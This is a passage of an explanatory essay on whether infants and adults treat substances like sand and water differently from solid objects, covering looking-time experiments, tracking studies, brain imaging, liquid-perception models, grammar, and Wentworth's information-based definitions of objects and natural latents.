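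The two-screen result for sand is less clear than it appears in the table. Before the test, infants in the sand group looked at one pile for 6.9 seconds and at two piles for 4.7, whereas infants in both object groups preferred two items. This starting preference accounts for all of the negative figure, because during the test the infants looked at one pile and at two piles for 3.6 seconds each. In the test trials alone, the sand group differed reliably from the flexible-object group but not from the rigid-object group. Still, only 12 of the 31 infants who saw sand in the two experiments shifted in the expected direction, so there is no sign that the infants noticed the missing pile.

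A preference for familiar sights can't explain these results. In every condition, the single item at the end was the same one the infant had seen before the screen went up. If infants looked at it longer just because it was familiar, they should have done so with sand too.

Infants also form expectations about sand that they can't see, so we shouldn't conclude that hidden sand ceases to exist for an 8-month-old. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues mention an experiment by Baillargeon in which infants looked longer when sand went into a closed container and came out at the other end. When the container was an open tube, they looked longer if the sand didn't come out. In another experiment, infants looked longer when sand poured onto a shelf turned up underneath it. But they seem to lose track of the fact that there were two portions.

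### Blocks, crackers and things that break

Infants have similar trouble with solid things that come apart. Chiang and Wynn (2000), in *Infants' tracking of objects and collections*, showed 8-month-olds pyramids made of blocks. Two pyramids went behind two screens, and when the screens came away, only one pyramid was left. Infants noticed the disappearance if the pyramids had stayed whole. If they had first watched the experimenter take the pyramids apart and rebuild them, they looked no longer at the remaining pyramid than when they had seen the experimenter remove the other one.

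Both kinds of pyramid looked the same as they went behind the screens, so the difference must have come from what the infants had seen happen to them. This fits Spelke's definition, which requires the parts of an object to stay connected over time as well as touch at a given moment. But Chiang and Wynn also found that infants could track the pile if they saw the blocks clearly separated before the experimenter piled them up, or if they already had experience with the blocks.

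Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002), in *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, put crackers one at a time into two containers and let 10- and 12-month-olds crawl to whichever they wanted. Infants chose the larger amount when the choice was one cracker against two, or two against three. They failed with three against four, two against four and even three against six. If they were estimating amounts, two against four should have been as easy as one against two, since the ratio is the same. The failures make more sense if infants keep a separate mental record of each cracker, which psychologists call an object file, and can manage only about three in each container.

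Cheries, Mitroff and colleagues (2008), in *Cohesion as a constraint on object persistence in infancy*, changed this task by having the experimenter visibly split one of the crackers in half. Infants then no longer reliably chose the container with more. The team controlled for the total amount of cracker and for the extra movements. The cracker and its halves are all solid objects, so a missing concept of sand or water can't explain the failure.

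A likely explanation is that after a cracker breaks, the infant has a mental record of one object but sees two pieces. Either piece, or both together, could be the original cracker. The same ambiguity arises with thousands of grains as soon as sand leaves the cup.

### What infants expect of water and sand

Knowing how a substance behaves is a different skill from keeping count of portions. Hespos, Ferry and Rips (2009) tested this knowledge in *Five-Month-Old Infants Have Different Expectations for Solids and Liquids*, without hiding anything from the infants. They put blue water in one clear glass and blue resin in another, and the two looked identical while the glasses stood still. When they tilted and rolled the glasses, the surface of the water stayed level, while the resin moved with the glass. Half of the 32 infants watched the water until they lost interest, and the other half watched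 the resin.

All the infants then saw two new events: blue water pouring from one glass into another, and a blue solid tumbling across. Infants who had watched the water looked longer at the tumbling solid, and those who had watched the resin looked longer at the pouring water. Of the 32 infants, 26 looked longer at the event that didn't match what they had seen. The average looking time was 37 seconds for the mismatched event and 28 seconds for the matching one.

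The infants might simply have noticed that pouring water moves like tilted water. To rule this out, the team ran a second experiment in which neither material moved by itself during the test. An experimenter lowered a pipe into the glass, and it either went to the bottom or stopped at the surface. Infants who had seen the contents slosh about looked longer when the pipe stopped at the surface, and those who had seen them stay put looked longer when it went through. According to the paper, 26 of 30 infants fit this pattern, although its figures for the two groups add up to only 24. Either number is far above chance. So five-month-olds who had seen only how the contents moved could predict a different property, whether a solid could pass through them.

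Infants drink milk and take baths, so they might have learned about liquids in particular. For this reason, Hespos, Ferry and colleagues (2016) also tested less familiar substances in *Five-Month-Old Infants Have General Knowledge of How Nonsolid Substances Behave and Interact*. Five-month-olds expected water to pass through a grid and a matching solid to get stuck. Infants who saw sand shift in a tilted cup expected it to pass through a grid too, and those who saw tiny glass balls shift in a cup expected a solid object to sink into them. Few of these infants can have had much experience with glass balls, so their expectations seem to cover loose matter in general.

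But an infant could get all these answers right while knowing only about solids, by noticing that something isn't behaving like an object and predicting the opposite of whatever an object would do. Objects tumble out of a glass and stop a pipe, so the infant would expect this thing to do neither. Alissa Ferry acknowledged a version of this problem in Medical Xpress (2016), saying that the earlier work could not establish whether infants knew how a liquid should behave or just expected it to differ from a solid. The grid experiments extended the findings to new materials, but those materials still did the opposite of what an object would do.

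### One pour, one pile

Anderson, Hespos and Rips (2018), in *Five-month-old infants have expectations for the accumulation of nonsolid substances*, looked for a prediction about substances that can't be made by simply reversing how objects behave. Sand poured in one place makes one pile, and sand poured in two places makes two. The number of apples stays the same whether they are dropped in one place or two, so knowing that sand behaves unlike apples doesn't help predict the number of piles.

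Half of the 34 infants repeatedly watched an experimenter pour a single cup of black sand behind a screen. The other half watched the experimenter pour two small glasses of sand at once, about 15 centimetres apart. During the test, the screen came away after each pour to reveal either one pile or two. To show the infants the wrong number of piles, the experimenter used a hidden metal divider to split a single stream into two piles, or a hidden funnel to bring two streams together.

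Infants looked longer when the number of piles didn't match the number of pours. After one pour, they looked at two piles for an average of 36 seconds and at one pile for 27. After two pours, they looked at one pile for 29 seconds and at two piles for 23. Of the 34 infants, 24 looked longer at the mismatch, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in forty. There were always 130 grams of sand in total, so the infants could not have been responding to a difference in amount.

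However, every pour came from its own cup, so infants may have been matching the number of piles to the number of cups, regardless of where the sand fell. In a second experiment with 32 infants, Anderson and colleagues separated the number of cups from the number of piles. Some infants saw one cup pour half its sand on the left and half on the right, which should make two piles. Others saw two cups pour into a single merged stream, which should make one.

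This time the infants performed at chance. Fifteen looked longer when the piles matched the number of pours, and 17 when they matched the number of cups. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as an early understanding of how sand accumulates that works only when both cues agree. They also point out that infants who treated the sand like objects should have expected two piles in both conditions, since two objects dropped in the same spot are still two objects, but the infants showed no such expectation.

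The second experiment weakens the evidence from the first more than this interpretation suggests. An adult who knows how sand piles up ignores the cups and watches where the sand lands. Infants who merely associated "one" with "one" and "two" with "two" would also do well when the number of cups matched the number of pours, and would also not know what to expect when the numbers differed. So five-month-olds can connect pouring with the number of piles, but they may not understand why pouring produces that number.

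Even that is more than the 8-month-olds managed in 2002. The younger infants may have done better partly because they saw the same pour many times before the test. They also saw all the sand fall at once, whereas the older infants had to remember a pile already behind a screen and then add a second one to it.

### More sand and less sand

Infants can also notice how much stuff there is without dividing it into items. In *Infants make quantity discriminations for substances*, Hespos, Dora and colleagues (2012) repeatedly poured sand onto a plate, one pile at a time and with no screen. Half of the infants got used to 30 grams and the other half to 120 grams, and then all of them saw both amounts. Of the three-month-olds, 23 of 30 looked longer at the new amount, as did 21 of 30 seven-month-olds and 23 of 28 ten-month-olds. They may have been judging the pile's height or width instead of its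 volume, but those are also measures of amount.

When the team reduced the difference to 30 grams versus 60, only 44 of 82 infants looked longer at the new amount, close to half. Girls seemed to notice the change, but boys did not. This sex difference may be a fluke, because the 2018 pouring experiment found one in the other direction. In that experiment, boys responded to the mismatch after both one pour and two, while girls responded only after one.

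By six months, infants can notice when solid objects or pictures double in size or number. Their trouble noticing when sand doubles suggests that they weren't treating the settled heap as a solid. This difficulty may also help explain the 2002 result. Two piles contain twice as much sand as one, so an infant who had lost count of the piles could in principle have noticed that half the sand was missing. But a two-to-one difference was apparently too small for many infants to detect.

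Infants find larger differences in amount easier to detect, even when the stuff goes out of sight. Medical Xpress' *Researcher studies how infants compare quantities* (2010) describes work by Kristy vanMarle, who found that infants from 10 months old choose the larger of two amounts if the difference is big enough. With Cheerios, they succeeded at a ratio of four to one but not at two to one. Gao, Levine and Huttenlocher (2000) showed 9-month-olds a clear container a quarter full of red liquid, hid it, and poured in another half a container. Infants looked longer when the container was revealed to be still a quarter full than when it was three-quarters full. The container may have helped by keeping the liquid in one place and giving infants something to measure it against.

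Hespos and colleagues suggest that infants who see two similar piles quickly forget one of them. The number of piles may not be worth remembering, because piles scatter and regroup so easily, while the amount of juice or cereal matters to a baby. This fits the 2002 experiment, in which infants didn't notice a missing pile, and Rosenberg and Carey's (2009) finding that infants couldn't tell one pile from two but did better with solid objects under comparable demands on memory. The 2018 pouring experiment fits less well, since infants there did tell one pile from two. They could have gone by size, because a single pile held 130 grams and each of two piles held 65, but older infants mostly missed the same two-to-one difference.

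### Counting groups that move

Infants seem to find it easier to treat a group as one item when its members move together, like a flock, than when they sit still, like a heap of blocks. Wynn, Bloom and Chiang (2002), in *Enumeration of collective entities by 5-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can treat a moving group as one item. Science News' *Numbers in Mind* describes the design. Half of the 24 infants watched two groups of three red dots travel up a computer screen, and the other half watched four groups of three. Once they lost interest, all the infants saw two groups of four dots alternating with four groups of two. Both displays had eight dots, so the infants couldn't tell them apart by the number of dots. They looked much longer at the display whose number of groups was new to them.

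So five-month-olds can individuate aggregates whose parts don't touch. Under Spelke's boundedness principle alone, both displays would contain eight objects. The infants may well have seen eight dots, but they also picked out the groups, and shared motion is the obvious cue.

Following these groups of dots was much easier than following a real flock. The dots moved in a straight line in full view, and no group lost members to another, so infants never had to decide whether a group was still the same one after a change. Chiang and Wynn's infants had to make that decision about each dismantled pyramid and then remember what was behind a screen. Infants may therefore need less cohesion to count something they can see than to keep track of it once it is hidden.

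### No concept of stuff, separate rules or a tracking limit?

Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed in 2007 that infants have principled expectations about objects but not about stuff. Infants' failures with sand seemed to support this, but the experiments with water, sand and glass balls are strong evidence against it. Infants who had seen a surface stay level in a tilted glass expected a pipe to sink into the contents, and they would have had no reason to expect this if they had no notion of stuff.

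Hespos and her colleagues think that infants have separate rules for stuff, and Rips and Hespos (2015) cite the water experiments as evidence that infants anticipate the distinctive behaviour of stuff. The best support for this view is that infants use one cue, the way the contents of a glass move, to make several further predictions about different materials, as we would expect if things and stuff were two distinct kinds. But the only attempt described here to rule out "the opposite of an object" gave a mixed result. Most of the positive evidence also comes from one laboratory, with about 16 infants in each group, so replications by other teams would be valuable.

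Children's later word learning suggests that any rules for stuff start out weaker than those for objects. Two-year-olds tend to extend the name of a solid object to other things of the same shape, and the name of a nonsolid to other stuff of the same material. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* (2022) reviews evidence that children learn to extend names by material later than by shape, and do so less consistently. In one study, they extended names by material when the samples matched in both material and colour, but in a later study they did not when only the material matched.

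A limit on tracking best explains the failures to keep count. If infants follow things by opening one object file for each, they will have trouble whenever a thing falls apart, whether it is a sand pile, a pyramid or a cracker, however much they know about the material. Adults show a related weakness when they try to follow things that pour. The limit can't be one of memory alone, because infants remember solid objects under the same conditions. It also isn't absolute, because experience with the blocks was enough to overcome it. This explanation is compatible with separate rules for stuff, since an infant could know that sand pours and still have no way to keep track of two portions of it.

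These experiments don't settle whether objecthood comes in degrees for infants. In the 2002 experiment, infants could follow the flexible object behind two screens but not behind one, which places it between the other two objects. But that may only mean that some objects are harder to track than others. The experiments on what infants expect of stuff mostly compared clear extremes, such as water and hard resin. Anderson and colleagues list thickness, as in oil compared with honey, among the properties that researchers should test next. If infants have two sharply separate categories, their expectations should switch abruptly at some thickness. If objecthood is a matter of degree for them, their expectations should weaken gradually.

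## Do adults and their brains handle stuff differently from things?

The infants may have failed because they didn't know how pouring substances behave. Adults know that sand pours and honey drips, so if they still struggle to follow something that pours, there must be another reason. They can also lie still in a brain scanner or estimate how much of a spill will end up in a cup, so researchers don't have to rely on looking times alone.

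### Following things that pour

Pylyshyn and Storm tested how many things people can follow at once by asking them to track identical shapes on a screen (*Tracking multiple independent targets*, 1988). In a typical version of this task, called multiple-object tracking, eight squares appear and rings briefly mark four of them. The rings vanish, the squares move unpredictably for several seconds, and when they stop, the person has to point out the four that had rings. Because the squares look the same, the person has to keep following the right ones to succeed. Someone who picked four at random would get two right on average.

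Pylyshyn and Storm proposed that the visual system has a small number of pointers, each of which stays with one item as it moves. A pointer is more like a finger resting on the item than a description of it. But Holcombe (2023) reports in *Attending to Moving Objects* that the number of items people can follow varies with the display, and that the left and right halves of the visual field each have their own limit.

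vanMarle and Scholl (2003), in *Attentive Tracking of Objects Versus Substances*, used this task to compare things with stuff. People could easily follow four of eight items when each one moved as a whole. They could not do it when the items "poured" from place to place, although the paths and speeds were the same. A pouring item stretched out towards its next position, and its back end then drew in behind it, much as a puddle might drain from one spot to another.

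Pouring items have no constant shape and don't move as cohesive bodies, so either property could explain why people had trouble tracking them. vanMarle and Scholl tested both. People could track items that deformed as they moved, and they could also track collections of separate pieces. The trouble came from the stretching and shrinking, which vanMarle and Scholl think made it unclear where each item was. Honey running from a jar to a slice of toast, for example, is in the jar, on the toast and in between, whereas a moving cup has one location at any moment.

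This is surprising if cohesion is what makes something an object, because adults can evidently follow things that lack it. It fits better with the finding that five-month-olds counted groups of moving dots. A tight flock has many pieces but a fairly definite position, so it may be easier to follow than a stream of water, which is in one piece.

A later study suggests that some of the difficulty has little to do with stuff. Howe, Holcombe and colleagues (2013), in *Visually Tracking and Localizing Expanding and Contracting Objects*, tested six explanations for the pouring result and found support for two. First, stretching items tend to overlap and crowd one another, which would make any display harder to follow. Second, people found it harder to locate a stretching item even when they had only one to attend to, which no theory of tracking at the time could explain.

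Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which things the tracking system picks out. One view, based on Spelke's idea of an object, is that object files are tuned to cohesive, bounded bodies. On this view, pouring items are hard to track because they aren't objects. In *What Do Object Files Pick Out?*, the philosopher E. J. Green argues that the system follows anything grouped by perceptual cues such as closeness, similarity and shared motion. These cues can group both a cup and a cluster of dots, so the system isn't limited to Spelke's objects.

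*Ensemble perception during multiple-object tracking* describes work by Steven Yantis in which people tracked targets more accurately when they could group them into an imaginary polygon. Their ability to maintain this grouping depended partly on whether the targets moved in a coordinated way.

Someone who prefers the Spelke view could reply that the tracking system is for bodies even though it accepts the flat shapes on a screen used in tracking experiments, just as a smoke alarm is still a smoke alarm when steam sets it off. This is a fair point about what the system is for. It is less convincing about what the system responds to, because people tracked vanMarle and Scholl's collections even though they lacked cohesion. The infants who lost count after a cracker broke seem to favour the Spelke view, but a break also makes it unclear which piece the infant's record belongs to. The trouble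 in both cases may be that the tracking system has to follow one thing and can't tell where it went.

If Green is right, tracking somewhat supports the graded view. Grouping cues can be strong or weak, so people should find a flock easy to follow while it is compact and harder as it spreads out. Water should be trackable as a puddle, hard to track while it runs across the floor, and trackable again once it settles.

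### Blocks, cloth, water and sand in the brain scanner

Until recently, neuroscientists studied how the brain represents objects almost entirely by using rigid ones. Two brain systems were especially well known. The lateral occipital complex, near the back of the brain, helps people see three-dimensional shape. The frontoparietal physics network, further forward and higher up, responds more when people make a physical judgement, such as whether a tower of blocks is stable, than when they judge the tower's colour. Neither finding shows whether these systems handle matter in general or only solid objects.

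Paulun, Pramod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dissociable cortical regions represent things and stuff in the human brain* using functional MRI, which estimates the activity of each small piece of brain tissue from changes in blood oxygen. They made realistic four-second animations of rigid objects, deformable objects, liquids and grains. The animations showed each material going down stairs, hitting an obstacle and being tilted back and forth in a transparent container, with ten versions of each combination. For comparison, the team also showed moving coloured noise on the same backgrounds.

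In the first experiment, 14 people watched videos for a change of colour, a task that didn't require them to think about materials. They could look wherever they liked. They also saw scrambled versions of the videos, each cut into a 50-by-50 grid with the squares shuffled. In the second experiment, another 14 people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, in case people move their eyes differently when they watch water. They saw both the videos and still frames from them.

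The physics network responded more strongly to all four materials than to the scrambled videos or the noise, and more strongly to things than to stuff. In the first experiment, the average response was 0.73 for things and 0.56 for stuff, on a scale where only the relative sizes matter. In the second, the figures were 0.46 and 0.39. The gap was still statistically significant, but it shrank from 0.71 to 0.29 standard deviations, and with 14 people in each experiment, neither estimate of its size is precise.

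The lateral occipital complex also responded to all four materials, but Paulun and colleagues found no significant difference between its responses to things and to stuff. If the region represented fixed shapes, it should have responded only weakly to water. Paulun and colleagues suggest that it may respond to changes of shape, which would help people tell water from liquid soap by how each pours from the bottle.

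Still frames produced no significant difference between things and stuff in either system. The physics network's preference therefore seems to depend on how the materials move, although still frames may produce a difference too small for the experiment to detect. Simple features such as brightness probably don't explain the main results, because the primary visual cortex, which handles such features, responded more to the noise and the scrambled videos than to the real ones.

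The team then combined data from all 28 people to look for smaller regions with a clearer preference. They used half of each person's data to find candidate regions and the other half to check them, because a region chosen for a large difference will show that difference in the same data even if it arose by chance. Counting the two sides of the brain separately, eleven regions preferred things and two preferred stuff. Both stuff regions were on the right, though a follow-up analysis found the same preference in the matching places on the left. Within the lateral occipital complex, an upper part preferred things and a lower part preferred stuff. The physics network was similarly divided, with a region that preferred stuff next to areas that preferred things.

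Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than the overall gap in the physics network, which could arise if people found bouncing blocks more interesting than trickling sand. But greater interest in blocks wouldn't make some regions respond more to sand.

Paulun and colleagues suggest that the two sets of regions may represent things and stuff by different methods, as computer games do when they simulate physics. Games usually represent a solid object as a mesh, a net of points with fixed connections, and a fluid as a set of particles that can move past one another. Each point in a mesh keeps its neighbours however much the net bends, which is close to what Spelke meant by cohesion. The team acknowledges that the experiments don't test this hypothesis. They also suggest a more mundane explanation for the lateral occipital complex, that its two parts respond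 to the different shapes that things and stuff tend to have. They attribute the response of another stuff-preferring area, lower in the brain, to texture.

### Two kinds or a matter of degree?

In their 2025 comment, Hespos and colleagues welcomed the study as the first neural evidence linking the perception of substances to particular subregions. They emphasized that activity did not differ between rigid and squishy objects, or between liquids and grains. This is good evidence for the two-kinds view. Cloth grouped with blocks even though it changes shape, as expected if the brain sorts matter by cohesion. If the brain sorted matter by rigidity, cloth should fall between a block and water.

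However, finding no difference in average activity is weak evidence that the brain processes things and stuff in the same way. Suppose half the neurons in a patch of tissue respond only to rigid objects and the other half only to squishy ones. The patch will be equally active for both, so its average won't reveal the difference. Hespos and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the pattern of activity across a region, which can differ even when the average doesn't. Averaging also hid a difference in the lateral occipital complex, which as a whole responded equally to things and stuff, even though one of its two parts responded more to things and the other more to stuff.

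Average activity also can't show what a region computes. A region that responds strongly to honey might be estimating its thickness, predicting where it will go or just registering its glossy highlights. Average activity can't show that people need the region to deal with honey, either. For that, researchers would have to disrupt the region or find patients with damage to it.

Supporters of the graded view can point out that both large systems responded to all four materials, and that the subregions' preferences are differences of degree. In their comment, Hespos and colleagues contrast the result with earlier work on faces and places, which activate different regions of the brain. They suggest that because things and stuff divide the same regions between them, the relationship between the two may be more flexible. But a graded response doesn't imply a graded category, just as a thermostat's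 sensor may respond a little to every temperature even though the heating is only ever on or off.

The larger problem is that all four materials were clear examples of things or stuff. Nobody in the scanner saw wet clay, half-set jelly or slow putty, and a brain with two sharp categories could respond to blocks and water in the same way as a brain with a sliding scale. A better test would show a series of materials that run from solid to runny in small steps. The two-kinds view predicts that activity will shift abruptly to the stuff regions at some point in the series, while the graded view predicts a gradual shift. The study also had no clouds or flocks, though Paulun and colleagues list clouds among the "visual non-objects" for future work.

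### How people judge liquids

People are very good at judging a liquid's thickness by sight. Van Assen, Barla and Fleming (2018), in *Visual Features in the Perception of Liquids*, showed observers computer animations of liquids that ranged from water to molten glass. When 32 liquids were poured onto the same object, true viscosity accounted for 96 percent of the variation in people's average ratings. The figure was 92 percent when seven liquids appeared in eight very different scenes, including ones where they oozed through holes or turned a waterwheel. However, the same liquid looked somewhat thicker in some scenes than in others.

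To find out how people judge viscosity, the team asked other observers to rate 20 features of the same videos, such as clumping and elongation, without mentioning viscosity. The ratings reduced to four factors: how far the liquid spread out, how irregular its shape was, how straight and angular it looked, and how it moved. A weighted sum of these factors, using weights taken only from the pouring scene, accounted for 88 percent of the variation in viscosity ratings in the eight new scenes. So people may judge viscosity from a few visible properties of shape and motion, without working out the physics.

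Zhang, Bi and Yildirim (2022), in *Perception of liquids relies on generalizable, physics-based representations*, favour a different explanation. They made 30 animations from six kinds of scene and five viscosities, showed people pairs from different scenes, and asked how similar the liquids' viscosities were. The ratings followed the true differences in viscosity, whichever two kinds of scene people were comparing. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people represent the liquid's physical properties separately from the scene. But van Assen's four factors also carry over from one scene to another, so good generalization alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

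In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Computational models reveal intuitive physics and statistical cues...*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared a physics-based model called Ripple with a neural network that had learned to estimate viscosity from animations. Ripple explained a substantial part of people's judgements that the network did not, and the team concludes that people use both visual cues and something like simulation.

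In computer-generated scenes, whether a liquid looks like milk or water has little effect on how thick people think it is. Appearance may matter more with real liquids. *Both optical and rheological properties contribute to viscosity judgements when comparing real liquids using vision and touch* (2025) reports, as its title indicates, that people's judgements of real liquids depend on both how they look and how they flow.

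Predicting where a liquid will go is harder than judging its thickness. In *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019) showed people still pictures of a liquid above solid obstacles. In the first experiment, 65 people estimated how much water or honey would end up in each of two basins. In the second, 21 people estimated how much of each liquid would land in a cup, in scenes the team had chosen because water and honey would behave very differently.

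The team's main model represents the liquid as about 50 particles. At each step, a computer calculates how crowded each particle is by its neighbours, giving more weight to nearer ones. Crowding creates pressure that pushes particles apart, and friction between neighbours makes the liquid thicker. The computer then moves every particle slightly and repeats the process. The model also slows the particles artificially, on the assumption that people underestimate how energetically water falls and splashes.

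The table shows how closely people's average predictions matched this model and several others. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation, and a negative number means that people tended to predict more liquid reaching the target in scenes where the model predicted less. The first row has two figures for honey, one from a simulation with sticky particles and one from a simulation with extra slowing.

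| Model | Water, two basins | Honey, two basins | Water, cup | Honey, cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 fluid particles | 0.92 | 0.79 and 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.81 and 0.82 |
| Solid marbles that collide | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Separate paths with simple rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Always go downhill | 0.58 | 0.73 | −0.22 | 0.79 |
| Neural network trained on outcomes | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
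| More accurate simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The crude particle model matches people better than the more accurate simulation does in all four columns, so it seems to reproduce some of people's mistakes. Bates and colleagues chose its settings partly to fit the first experiment, which makes its match there look better, but they kept almost all of those settings for the second. The model also needs very little computation. Video games typically use thousands of particles for a liquid, and engineers may use millions.

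The marble model is more relevant to whether people treat stuff as a separate kind. It represents water as 25 small solid balls that follow the collision rules games use for ordinary objects, and it predicts people's judgements about water almost as well as the fluid model. People may therefore need no special mental mechanism for water if they can imagine it as a collection of small things. Honey fits this idea less well, because the marble model did badly with it in the cup experiment. But honey mostly clings to obstacles and drips straight down, and the rule "always go downhill" was enough to match people's predictions there.

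The best argument for the fluid model is that it is the only one that does at least moderately well in every case. It did worst on water and the cup, where people also agreed less with one another and a minority made predictions unrelated to what would really happen. Bates and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that similar models can match people's judgements about sand.

Both lines of research show that people can see fine differences in how runny liquids are, but people may still see a sharp boundary between liquids and solids. Van Assen and colleagues point out that their four factors explain how runny something looks once people recognize it as a liquid, but not how they recognize it. Many solid things are also irregular, spread out and moving.

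### Rice, lentils and grammar

Hespos and colleagues count grammar as further evidence for two kinds, and in some cases the grammar closely matches the physical difference. English speakers say "an egg" when it is whole but "some egg" when it has lost its cohesion and is smeared on a shirt. The two types of noun also differ in whether they apply to parts, since half of some water is still water but half of a cup is not a cup.

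In Mandarin, a number usually can't attach directly to a noun, so speakers put a classifier in between, and "three apples" is roughly "three units apple". In this respect, Mandarin nouns resemble English mass nouns. Mandarin speakers still separate things that come in ready-made units from stuff that doesn't, mainly through the choice of classifier. The general classifier *ge* works for apples but not for water, which needs a word such as *bei*, "cup".

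The correspondence breaks down for small grains. Rice and lentils both pour out of a bag, settle into a heap and take the shape of the pan, yet English speakers ask how much rice there is and how many lentils. Size can't be the reason, because "gravel" is a mass noun and its stones are usually bigger than lentils. Handling can't be the reason either, because hardly anyone deals with lentils one at a time. In Russian, the ordinary word for peas, *gorokh*, is a mass noun, and a speaker who means a single pea uses a longer form, *goroshina*. English once had a similar mass noun, "pease", which survives in "pease pudding". Speakers came to hear its final sound as a plural ending and invented the singular "pea".

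These cases are less damaging to the two-kinds view than they look. Half a heap of lentils is still lentils and half a heap of rice is still rice, so a plural count noun works much like a mass noun when it describes a heap. The main difference is that English has a single word for one lentil but needs the phrase "a grain of rice" for one piece of rice. But like "furniture", these cases show that we can't tell things from stuff by grammar alone. When matter is made of small pieces, speakers can attend to the pieces or to the bulk, and in each language the choice is fixed word by word.

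People can also think of a solid body as both a thing and stuff. Rips and Hespos give the example of a cat, whose tissue gradually sloughs off and is replaced. People think of the cat as one lasting animal and also as the flesh and fur that make it up at the moment, and they rarely confuse the two. Calling something a thing or stuff may therefore sometimes be a choice between two descriptions of the same matter, which is closer to the view that objecthood depends on the observer's purposes.

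Nobody knows how the brain's preferences for things and stuff relate to grammar, and Paulun and colleagues list this among their open questions. Videos of pouring rice and pouring lentils could provide a useful test, because the two move in much the same way but "rice" is a mass noun in English and "lentils" is a plural count noun. If the stuff regions respond more to rice than to lentils in English speakers, grammar is probably affecting how they see it.

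## Does defining objects by the information they send elsewhere cover matter that flows?

Looking times, brain scans and grammar show how people divide up matter, but not whether those divisions reflect structure in the matter itself, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. John Wentworth has proposed a definition of an object that mentions neither people nor cohesion. Roughly, it places an object's boundary so as to minimise the length of a summary of everything inside that is relevant to the rest of the world.

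### Keeping track of a flower

Wentworth's example is a simulation of a garden that follows every molecule. Someone outlines one flower at the start, and a program must then track that flower well enough to list its molecules or draw it without the background at any later moment. The program may stop if the flower rots away, but it must keep tracking the flower when it moves, blooms or replaces most of its molecules, and it must not switch to a similar flower nearby.

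The obvious definitions of the flower as an object all fail. If it is the set of molecules inside the line at the start, those molecules soon scatter as the flower replaces them. If it is the region inside the line, it stays behind when the flower moves. If it is whatever looks like the original, blooming changes the flower's appearance, and a neighbouring flower may match the original better. A definition closer to Spelke's, a dense region that stays connected over time, fails when the flower is submerged in water, because the water is also dense and touches every petal.

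Wentworth instead sorts the variables in the simulation into three groups. X is everything inside a proposed boundary, Y is everything far away, and Z is the noisy matter in between. Each variable describes one place at one time, so the boundary runs through time as well as space. The noise in Z wipes out most of the information that leaves X. Whatever gets through is the summary, f(X), and it satisfies

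P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

In words, someone who knows the summary can't predict distant things any better by learning more about X.

If the boundary follows the flower, the summary must include the flower's outline and colour, because these affect air currents, insects, raindrops and the light that reaches an eye. It can leave out how the cells inside are arranged, since almost nothing far away depends on that.

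Now suppose the boundary stays put while the flower moves out of it. The early flower is then part of X and the later flower is part of Y. The cells keep roughly the same arrangement, so their early positions predict their later ones very well, and the summary has to include all the early positions. If the outward effects take a thousand numbers to describe and the cells take a million, losing the flower makes the summary about a thousand times longer. Wentworth proposes that the right boundary is one where the summary is locally smallest, so that shifting the boundary slightly would lengthen it.

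Under this definition, an object can persist while its matter is replaced. When a new molecule replaces an old one in a cell wall, the wall is still in the same place, so the information stays with the flower. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing how the cells are arranged, only believing that they have some arrangement and that it lasts.

Many boundaries can qualify because the summary only has to be locally smallest. A petal is an object, but the north half of the flower is not. Wentworth accepts that the flower minus one particular cell is also an object. People would never think of it, but they can keep track of it once somebody points it out.

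Two of Wentworth's repairs to the proposal require choices. A very contorted boundary, following every particle that had touched the flower, might give an even shorter summary, so Wentworth adds a penalty for the boundary's complexity, and someone has to decide how to measure that complexity. Microwaves might also carry fine detail about the flower a long way, so Wentworth lets them count as "nearby" however far they travel. In the slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, each variable likewise has its own set of nearby variables. Wentworth suggests that in practice the far-away variables are those inside other objects, but placing one boundary then requires some idea of where the others are.

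The argument is hard to apply to matter that flows, mainly because it relies on hidden structure that lasts. Losing the flower is a serious fault in a boundary only because the cells keep their arrangement. Stirred water has no lasting arrangement, so losing track of how it is arranged is a much smaller fault.

Wentworth proposed testing the idea on a wave but did not run the test. Waves take much less computation to simulate than flowers and present some of the same difficulties. Water passes through a wave as the wave travels, the wave's shape may change, and similar waves may be nearby. A researcher could mark one crest in a simulation and compare a boundary that follows the crest with one that follows the water. But a smooth wave has little structure apart from its shape, so the wrong boundary might lengthen the summary by only a few numbers. The test would therefore show whether the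 definition still works without the flower's million hidden details.

### The definition of a natural latent

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell made the idea of a summary precise but did not try to define the boundary of an object. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the unknown bias of a coin. A latent Λ is a natural latent over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

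Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Once someone knows Λ, learning about one part doesn't help predict the other. Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit.

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error, ε, for each. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once one part is known. The mediation error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two parts, it equals the number of bits of information that one part still provides about the other once Λ is known.

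Their first theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. If each part alone reveals some fact, the parts share that fact, and the mediator must contain everything they share. When the two conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about the redundant latent once the mediator is known is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

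In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does it again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. Averaged over all possible biases, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer. With only three flips there would be no good natural latent, because a single flip reveals too little about the bias.

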